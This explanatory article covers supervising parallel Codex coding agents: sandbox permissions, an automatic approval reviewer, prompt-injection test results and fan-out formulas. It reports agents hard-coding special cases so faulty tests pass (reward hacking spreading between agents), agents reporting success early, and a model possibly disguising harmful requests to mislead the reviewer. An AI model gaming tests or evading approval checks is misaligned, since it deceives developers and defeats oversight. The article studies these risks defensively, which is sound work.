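Running the code gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. GPT-5-Codex already ran code and tests as part of a review. This works best when the agent under review didn't write the tests, because if it misunderstands a requirement, it can repeat the mistake in the test. In the double-payment example, the developer committed a failing test before either agent began its fix, so neither agent could choose the test its fix had to pass.

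### When the summary replaces reading the code

Developers are most tempted to rely on a summary when they have several changes waiting, and they can easily forget that a model wrote it. Codex could accurately summarize Monday's mistaken change as "removes old orders from the account page and adds a nightly cleanup", but a tired developer could approve it without realising that "cleanup" meant deleting customers' records.

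Some evidence suggests that the way a pull request is described influences reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by five coding agents and found that each agent described its changes in a distinct style. The styles were associated with differences in how much reviewers engaged, how fast they responded and how often they merged the change. The agents also differ in the quality and size of their changes, so the study doesn't prove that a polished description gets bad code accepted.

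A summary is still a good place to start. The developer can compare it with the list of changed files and should look closely at any file it doesn't mention. For a change to the wording of an email, this comparison and a quick look at the diff may be enough. If the change affects payments, passwords or stored customer data, the developer should read every changed line, even when Codex has left no comments.

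## Who approves an agent's actions while the developer is looking elsewhere?

Codex limits what an agent can do while it works because code review comes too late for some mistakes. A developer can reject a bad diff, but can't take back an email the agent has sent to customers or a password it has sent to the wrong website.

Most of an agent's actions run without individual approval because they stay inside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission. Either the developer or a second model can answer permission requests.

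### What Codex can do without asking

OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox limits both Codex's own file edits and the programs an agent starts, such as Git or a test runner. A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex asks to go beyond those limits.

An agent has to ask before using the internet or editing files outside its workspace. It also has to ask before taking some actions through connected apps, and always before one that the app labels as destructive. The default limits restrict writing more than reading, so developers who keep passwords in a file may want to add a setting that stops Codex from reading it.

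A few folders inside the workspace are read-only too. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, they include `.codex`, which can hold Codex settings, and `.git`, which holds the project's history. The protection also covers the shared Git folder that a worktree uses, so an agent normally needs permission to commit its work.

By September 2026, OpenAI offered three main permission modes, described in *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide. Developers can switch between them in the terminal with `/permissions`.

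| Mode | What Codex can do without asking | Who answers requests to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Edit files in the workspace and run routine local commands | The developer |
| Approve for me | The same | The automatic approval reviewer |
| Full access | Edit any file on the computer and use the network | Nobody, because Codex doesn't ask |

Codex's settings file offers finer control. A read-only sandbox suits questions about code that the agent shouldn't change. The `untrusted` approval policy makes Codex ask before running any command outside a small trusted set. The `never` policy stops Codex from asking for more access but doesn't grant any, so an agent in the default sandbox still can't use the network.

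Developers can also write rules that allow particular commands, forbid them, or make Codex ask first. For example, OpenAI (2026) lets its employees' agents view pull requests on GitHub without asking, because viewing them doesn't change anything.

### How a request reaches the developer

Suppose the `order-emails` agent tries to download a library for building email templates while the developer is working on `discount-codes`. The sandbox blocks the download, so Codex shows an approval request and the task waits, marked "Need input" in the agents view. According to Releasebot, terminal notifications for these requests have shown more of the command since version 0.168.0, and have distinguished requests for network access from requests for terminal input. This makes it easier for the developer to decide whether to switch tasks immediately.

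Approval requests from subagents can appear while the developer is reading the main agent's conversation. A code change from around February 2026, *Display pending child-thread approvals in TUI*, added a list of waiting requests above the composer. Each request shows the name of the session it came from, and the developer can press O to open that session before answering. The same change made subagents follow the approval policy of the agent that started them, whereas Codex had previously set them never to ask for approval.

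Other tasks continue while one agent waits for approval, but a main agent that needs a subagent's result may have to wait too. If the approval request arrives just after the developer has gone home, the job may make no progress until morning.

In `codex exec`, which runs Codex from a script with nobody there to answer, an action that needs new approval causes an error, according to *Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas* (2026). OpenAI normally sets the desktop app's scheduled tasks never to ask for approval, so actions beyond the sandbox fail there too. The agent can then try something else, or finish with part of the job undone. Before scheduling work overnight, a developer can run the same prompt in an ordinary session to see which permissions it needs.

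### The automatic approval reviewer

OpenAI released the automatic approval reviewer in April 2026 under the name Auto-review. Turning it on required three separate settings until August, when version 0.147.0 combined them in one option, as *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes:

```bash
codex --approve-for-me "Add the delivery date to order emails"
```

The agent works in the same sandbox as before. When it asks to act outside the sandbox, Codex sends the request to a separate agent whose only job is to decide whether to allow the action. OpenAI separated the two jobs because an agent trying to finish a task may treat a permission check as an obstacle.

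The reviewer sees the exact action and a shortened version of the conversation, including the developer's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and their output. It can look up missing information but rarely does. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

The reviewer then judges how risky the action is and whether the developer has authorised it. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs clear enough authorisation from the developer, and the reviewer denies anything it rates as critical. It would probably let an agent download a well-known email library, but it should stop one from sending the shop's customer list to an unfamiliar website. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

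After a denial, Codex sends the agent the reason, with instructions to find a safer approach or ask the developer, and not to pursue the same result indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A developer who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` and select the action for one more attempt. The reviewer takes that approval into account when it checks the new attempt, but can still deny it.

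The developer still decides whether Codex may use a particular app through Computer Use, which lets it control other programs on the computer. OpenAI's documentation for version 0.167.0 also describes command rules that require fresh human approval. The web shop's developer could write such a rule for the command that publishes a new version of the site, since customers would see any mistake immediately.

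*Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (2026) suggests that developers save one profile with a read-only sandbox and human approval for live systems, and another with automatic review for routine development. However, sessions started with `--profile` may stop when the terminal closes.

### How often does the reviewer get it wrong?

In the sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three, which fits OpenAI's broader estimate that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with automatic review.

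Such a high approval rate would be alarming if many of the requests were dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues therefore also tested the reviewer on artificial cases where it should have refused:

| Type of request | Share the reviewer denied |
|---|---|
| The agent goes too far by sending data somewhere unintended, weakening security or doing something irreversible | 90.3% |
| Hidden instructions lead the agent to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data | 99.3% |

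The second row concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page. The result falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed these added cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and its researchers often agreed.

The first row is more worrying for everyday work because no attacker is involved. The reviewer missed almost one in ten cases of an agent going too far. That is the share of such cases it missed, not the share of approved actions that are harmful. If agents had gone too far in ten of the 720 real requests, the reviewer would have let about one through at that rate, but nobody knows how many such requests there were.

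These tests used GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is now several versions old. OpenAI found that more capable models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, so a current reviewer may miss less. But OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company warns against treating it as a guarantee. A model that deliberately hid its purpose could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check anything.

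### Would a person do better?

OpenAI's main argument for the reviewer is that frequent approval requests make people careless. Some users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox. Others write rules that are far too broad, and OpenAI found a "sizable minority" of its own users allowing every command that starts with `python`. That rule allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data as well as run tests. Others approve requests they don't understand, because they are tired or lack the expertise.

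The evidence for the third habit, approving requests without reading them, is thin. OpenAI doesn't say how often people do this, and it has an interest in promoting its own alternative. But the habit is plausible, because the reviewer in OpenAI's sample approved about 100 requests for every one it denied. A developer who approved all the same requests without reading them would make the same decision as the reviewer about 99% of the time. Running several agents makes careful reading even harder.

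OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This shows that it would rarely block work that people allow. But if some of those users approved requests without reading them, their approval is poor evidence that the actions were safe.

A fair comparison would test people and the reviewer on the same mix of hundreds of harmless requests and a few dangerous ones. OpenAI published no detection rate for people, so its figures can't show which is better. For routine downloads, a reviewer that reads every request is probably safer than a developer who has stopped reading them. A person should still decide whether to publish the website or change customers' data, and will find it easier to concentrate if such requests are rare.

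The best way to reduce approval requests is to fit the sandbox to the work. If an agent often needs a second folder, the developer can add that folder to its workspace instead of approving each edit. OpenAI combines this kind of setup with automatic review. It requires employees' agents to run in a sandbox. It also allows expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its security team keeps logs of requests and decisions, which help it investigate unusual agent behavior.

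### When the permission system fails

Approval requests depend on the sandbox working. If a fault removes a restriction, the agent can do more without asking, and the developer sees nothing unusual.

Version 0.170.0 fixed a fault in which child threads could lose existing sandbox restrictions. A child thread is a session started from another one, such as a subagent's. For example, a developer might have limited the main agent to one folder and reasonably expected the same limit to apply to its subagents. The release notes don't give the number of affected sessions or mention any resulting damage. Anyone who uses subagents needs that version or a later one to get the fix.

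Recent releases also fixed other faults in how Codex handles approval requests. Until version 0.165.0, new terminal sessions could ignore the server's default choice of approval reviewer, so a request might not have gone to the reviewer an administrator expected. Since version 0.167.0, a request for network access closes when the connection attempt ends, so developers no longer answer requests for attempts that are already over. Simultaneous requests to reach the same address now appear one at a time.

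The sandbox had a more basic fault in 2025. Codex could base the sandbox's boundary on a folder the model chose, according to *CVE-2025-59532* in OSV, a public database of security faults. Version 0.39.0 tied the boundary to the folder where the user started the session instead.

These faults are a reason to keep important passwords and live databases out of an agent's reach altogether. A developer can't rely on approval requests to protect them if a bug in Codex might prevent a request from appearing.

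### Why "finished" doesn't mean "done properly"

An agent can respect every permission and still do the job badly. Suppose one of the web shop's tests contains a typo and expects shipping on a 30-euro order to cost 59 euros instead of 5.90. A good agent would report the error, but another might add a special case that charges 59 euros for orders of exactly 30 euros. Every test would then pass, and the agents view would mark the task "Ready". The automatic approval reviewer wouldn't see the edit, because the agent wouldn't need permission to make it.

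When an agent passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work, researchers call this reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how often coding agents do it and whether they pick it up from each other. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Most of them used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from before the GPT-6 series.

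Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass every test. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents worked alone. Others could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

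| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record contained only honest work | 4% |
| The record contained a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the teammate's cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump to 94% is very large. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Those 59 may have thought the rejected code was a method worth trying, since no honest solution could pass.

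Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents also helped to limit cheating, especially before the automatic check had accepted a cheat.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only problems with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary programming. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a similar doubt about OpenAI's July 2026 incident, because the agents that found an unsanctioned message board were probably already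 looking for ways to cheat.

A developer's separate Codex tasks are much less exposed to this kind of copying. The `discount-codes` and `order-emails` agents work on different problems in different worktrees, and Codex doesn't give them a shared list of accepted solutions. The 7% for agents working alone is therefore a closer comparison than the 94%, but it is still a poor estimate for newer models or for tasks without faulty tests.

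Bad work can still spread between tasks in other ways. Once the developer merges a special case into the main project, later agents can read it there. A fork carries any earlier cheating into the new session. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. A developer who finds a cheat is therefore better off starting a new session than forking the old one.

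The wording of the task may matter even when an agent works alone. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, compared with four of 68 team agents that weren't told this. Telling Codex to "make all the tests pass" could have a similar effect, although nobody has tested that. It would be safer to ask the agent to fix the shipping charge and report any test that looks wrong. The developer can then check the result with a few orders that the agent hasn't seen.

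## How many coding agents can one developer supervise?

Developers who use several coding agents typically run two to four at a time, but some run many more. The limit depends mainly on how long an agent can work without help and how much of the developer's time it needs when it stops. Researchers faced the same problem in the early 2000s when they tried to have one person operate several robots, and their formula is a useful starting point.

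### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Neglect time is how long a robot works usefully while the operator ignores it, and interaction time is how long it then needs the operator. For coding agents, the formula is:

```text
number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1
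```

Suppose each of the web shop's agents works usefully for 20 minutes, and the developer then spends 4 minutes reading the result and sending new instructions. While one agent works, the developer can attend to five others, so the limit is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6 agents.

If reading each diff properly adds 6 minutes, the limit falls to 20 / 10 + 1 = 3, although the agents are as good as before. Six minutes isn't a long review. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while an agent writes 140 to 200. Agents also spend time searching and testing, but the code they write in one minute can take the developer several minutes to read.

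Neglect time depends on the person as well as the machine, because operators who don't trust a robot step in sooner. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, base their version on activity time, how long a robot can act before it needs a new command. A coding agent might be able to work on the shop's payment code for an hour, but a careful developer would check it after ten minutes. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use a robot's tolerance of neglect to work out how much time its operator has for other robots.

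### What happens when agents have to wait?

The basic formula works only if agents need attention one after another. But `discount-codes` may ask a question while the developer is still reading the diff from `order-emails`. Later versions of the model therefore add waiting time to interaction time. If each agent waits 2 minutes on average, the limit in the first example falls from six agents to four (20 / (4 + 2) + 1 = 4.3).

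Waits also get longer as the developer adds agents. The table below assumes average runs of 20 minutes and uses a standard queueing calculation, in which the length of runs and interactions varies randomly:

| Agents | Average interaction | Interactions per hour | Average wait for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 minutes | 7.1 | 1.5 minutes |
| 6 | 4 minutes | 12.1 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 4.7 | 8 minutes |
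| 6 | 10 minutes | 5.9 | 31 minutes |

Doubling the number of agents raises output by about 70% when the developer checks their work quickly, but by only 25% when the developer reviews it carefully. With careful review, each agent spends longer waiting for the developer than working.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model predicts fan-out more accurately than the common models based on neglect time. The simple formula is still good enough to show why a few extra minutes of review matter so much.

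### Where coding agents differ from robots

A coding agent that has finished its task can usually wait without harm, so a developer can let results pile up over lunch. The main drawback is that the project's code keeps changing in the meantime, which makes merge conflicts more likely.

The number of agents is also a poor measure of output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. In the same way, switching to a slower model would let a developer supervise more agents without getting any more done.

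Neglect time is also hard to observe. A robot can make rapid progress towards its target and still be heading into a dead end, and a coding agent can work steadily for 20 minutes on the wrong feature. If the agent went wrong after two minutes, its useful neglect time was two minutes, but the developer learns this only during review.

Some work doesn't divide well. Sending five robots after two targets is pointless. Similarly, if the web shop has only three independent jobs, a fourth agent would either duplicate work or have to wait for another agent's code.

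Finally, interaction time grows with the number of agents, because the developer has more conversations to remember and takes longer to get back into each one. Olsen and Goodrich think this effort is probably the largest contributor to an upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

### What could the refresh change?

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. The table below applies these steps to OpenAI's DevDay features. I inferred its entries from how the features work and did not measure them.

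| Feature | What it could improve | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents view | Shorter waits and less time choosing a task | Understanding the task after opening it |
| Managed worktrees | Longer neglect time, because agents don't disturb each other's files | Merging the results |
| Session resuming and the full-screen interface | Less time finding out what the agent did | Judging whether it was right |
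| Voice and prompt editing | Less time giving instructions | Deciding what to ask for |
| Code review in the desktop app | Less time finding suspicious lines | Checking the findings and noticing what they miss |

The automatic approval reviewer, which is older than the refresh, could also lengthen neglect time, because agents stop less often for permission.

All of this helps less when the developer reviews more carefully. If the agents view saves one minute per interaction, a developer who spends 4 minutes on each could go from six agents to seven. For one who spends 10 minutes, the formula's result rises only from 3 to 3.2. Voice probably raises the limit least, since typing a command is rarely the main part of an interaction.

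### How many agents do developers run?

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft Research who regularly ran AI coding sessions in parallel. Eight usually had three sessions open, and most worked with two to four. Participants had typically run at most three to eight at once, but one engineering manager described sending small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, participants spent 45% of their coding time with several sessions and 49% with one.

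The developers mostly started a second session because they were waiting for the first. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) also found that developers reorganised their work around the time AI takes to respond.

Those who favoured many agents wanted to keep the agents and themselves busy. One compared it to full-time coding, because with five or six tasks running he was almost always answering a question or correcting a mistake. Another participant warned that keeping track of several features soon left your brain "fried", and had found that reconciling overlapping work in one project took longer than doing the jobs in sequence would have. Some kept agents in separate projects, and one used a single screen to avoid losing track.

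A developer who insists on one agent and a developer who recommends six could both be right, because they may be doing different work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on production software for businesses usually gave agents small jobs that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. One developer building a prototype reported runs of 20 to 25 minutes. If each run needs 4 minutes of interaction, the limit is 1.25 agents for one-minute runs and six for 20-minute runs.

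Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects, then looked for the same patterns in Reddit discussions. Developers reduced later supervision by planning in more detail, having other agents do some of the supervision and turning repeated advice into reusable instructions. Planning also takes attention, so it lets a developer supervise more agents only if it saves more time later than it takes at the start. Reusable instructions are the most likely to save time, because the developer writes them once and every later agent can use them.

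### An experiment with a supervision dashboard

Long and colleagues also tested whether better tools let people handle more agents. Their program, ParallelPilot, plans which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small apps, with six tickets (requested changes) and 20 minutes for each app. They used ParallelPilot for one app and GitHub Copilot without the added tools for the other, and the researchers varied the order.

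| Average result | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Output per minute rose by 63%, and the participants ran about one more agent at their busiest. They also noticed much more reliably when an agent had finished or needed them. But the differences in their sense of control and their success at redirecting agents were not statistically significant.

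This is the best available evidence that something like the agents view can help, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the dashboard, because ParallelPilot also planned the work and warned about tasks that would change the same file. More importantly, nobody had to review or merge code, so the experiment left out much of the interaction time in real projects. The researchers also didn't measure whether the extra tickets contained more defects.

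Some participants also felt less familiar with their work. Checking each session by hand had been tedious, but two of them said it helped them remember what each agent was doing. One developer reported "not thinking as hard" with ParallelPilot, and another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. If the agents view has the same effect, developers may need more time to get back into a task when something goes wrong.

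### Switching, fatigue and unfinished work

Switching between sessions was tiring even for people who did it by choice. Before the experiment, 14 of the 16 participants said it was mentally taxing, and 11 had missed changes in an agent's status. The manager who used 20 cloud sessions recalled returning to a window and finding he could not remember what he had told the agent there. Half of the 14 people interviewed kept notes in text files so that they or the next agent could resume the work.

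Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Most said that agents reduced their workload (83%) and made coding more enjoyable (72%). Yet half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was one such activity, and 58% rated it very or extremely demanding.

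Review was the clearest bottleneck, since 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produced. Agents also added work by reporting success too early, and 41% of developers often found parts of a supposedly finished job missing or broken. 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work tended to report lower job satisfaction and more self-doubt. These correlations were moderate (0.34 and 0.37) and don't show which came first. The respondents were volunteers from social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

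Self-reports are also unreliable evidence of speed. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with the tools. Neither the survey nor the ParallelPilot experiment compared defect rates between people supervising one agent and people supervising several.

### What companies say about output

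Company accounts are more positive. Kundel (2025), in *How Codex ran OpenAI DevDay 2025*, wrote that OpenAI employees often ran three or four independent tasks at once before the event. One had seven terminals open, each with Codex building a different small game. Employees preferred to describe a problem in a few short sentences, move on and check later.

The seven games were close to ideal for this way of working. Each was a single file, so the agents couldn't interfere with each other, and the developer could judge a result by playing it. A mistake in a demo game also does much less harm than one in a payment system.

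Long and colleagues cite a report in which Cursor, which sells a coding tool, says parallel agents can double the number of pull requests a team completes each week. They also cite a case study in which one developer used four agents to finish projects in half the time it took to work on them one after another. Neither figure includes later repairs. If the case study is accurate, the gain is large, but four independent workers might finish in a quarter of the time.

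### Do longer tasks raise the limit?

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In METR's original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

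A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, so it differs from neglect time (how long a developer can leave an agent alone). An agent may finish the same task far sooner than a person would. The time horizon is also set at a task length where the agent fails half its attempts, but a developer who leaves an agent alone needs to know what result to expect.

Longer runs let a developer supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than run time. Suppose better models double the web shop agents' neglect time from 20 to 40 minutes. If each result still takes 4 minutes to check, the limit rises from six agents to 11. If the diffs are also twice as long and take 8 minutes to check, the limit stays at six, and the developer has to understand larger changes each time.

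Whether a longer agent run means more review for the developer depends on how easily someone can check the result. If an agent is speeding up an online shop's search without changing what it finds, automatic tests can compare the old and new results in the same time, however long the agent worked. If it is redesigning the returns process, a longer run gives the developer more decisions to examine. According to Newsroom America, models still do worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

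Agents used by OpenAI's own researchers have improved quickly but still often need help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

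A developer who gave six agents tasks that each had a 46% chance of success could expect fewer than three correct results. The developer would also have to identify the correct ones, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that appears complete can need substantial correction.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's results exaggerate progress on real work. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted. For supervision, an 80% success threshold is more useful than a 50% one, because a developer who expects half the results to be wrong has to examine all of them closely.

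When agents can work unattended for longer, one developer can therefore supervise more of them on jobs with reliable automatic checks. On most other jobs, much of the developer's effort moves from answering questions during the run to reviewing a larger change afterwards.

### Usage limits and cost

A developer may reach a usage limit before running more agents than they can supervise. ChatGPT subscriptions include a limited amount of Codex use, and OpenAI offered extra credits for sale when it launched the desktop app in February. An allowance that would last one agent five hours would last six similar agents about 50 minutes. All six would reach the limit at about the same time, possibly leaving six unfinished diffs.

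In Wu and colleagues' survey, 39% of developers had hit a usage limit before completing a task, and only 9% said cost and limits had no effect on how they used agents. Checking `/usage` before starting several long tasks makes an interruption less likely. Developers can also choose a cheaper model for simple work. About three quarters of those surveyed already matched the model to the task's difficulty.

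At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. These researchers work for the company that runs the models, so their usage is a poor guide to a normal budget, but it shows how quickly use can grow when cost is no obstacle.

Failed attempts also use up the allowance. If half the tasks fail and the developer discards the results, each success takes about twice the allowance of a single run, plus the time spent on review. An extra agent is easiest to justify when the task is likely to succeed and someone can check the result quickly.

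### Finding a suitable number

A developer can work out how many agents to run from a few days of notes, but not from published averages. If the web shop's agents work for 15 minutes on average and each result takes 7 minutes to review and answer, the formula gives an estimate of 15 / 7 + 1 = 3.1, or three agents.

Olsen and Goodrich also describe a more direct method, which is to keep adding robots until performance stops improving. The developer could run two agents for a week, then three, then four, and count the changes from each week that reached the main project and didn't need repair within the following week. If three agents produce 20 such changes and four produce 21, the fourth agent is probably not worth the extra switching and cost.
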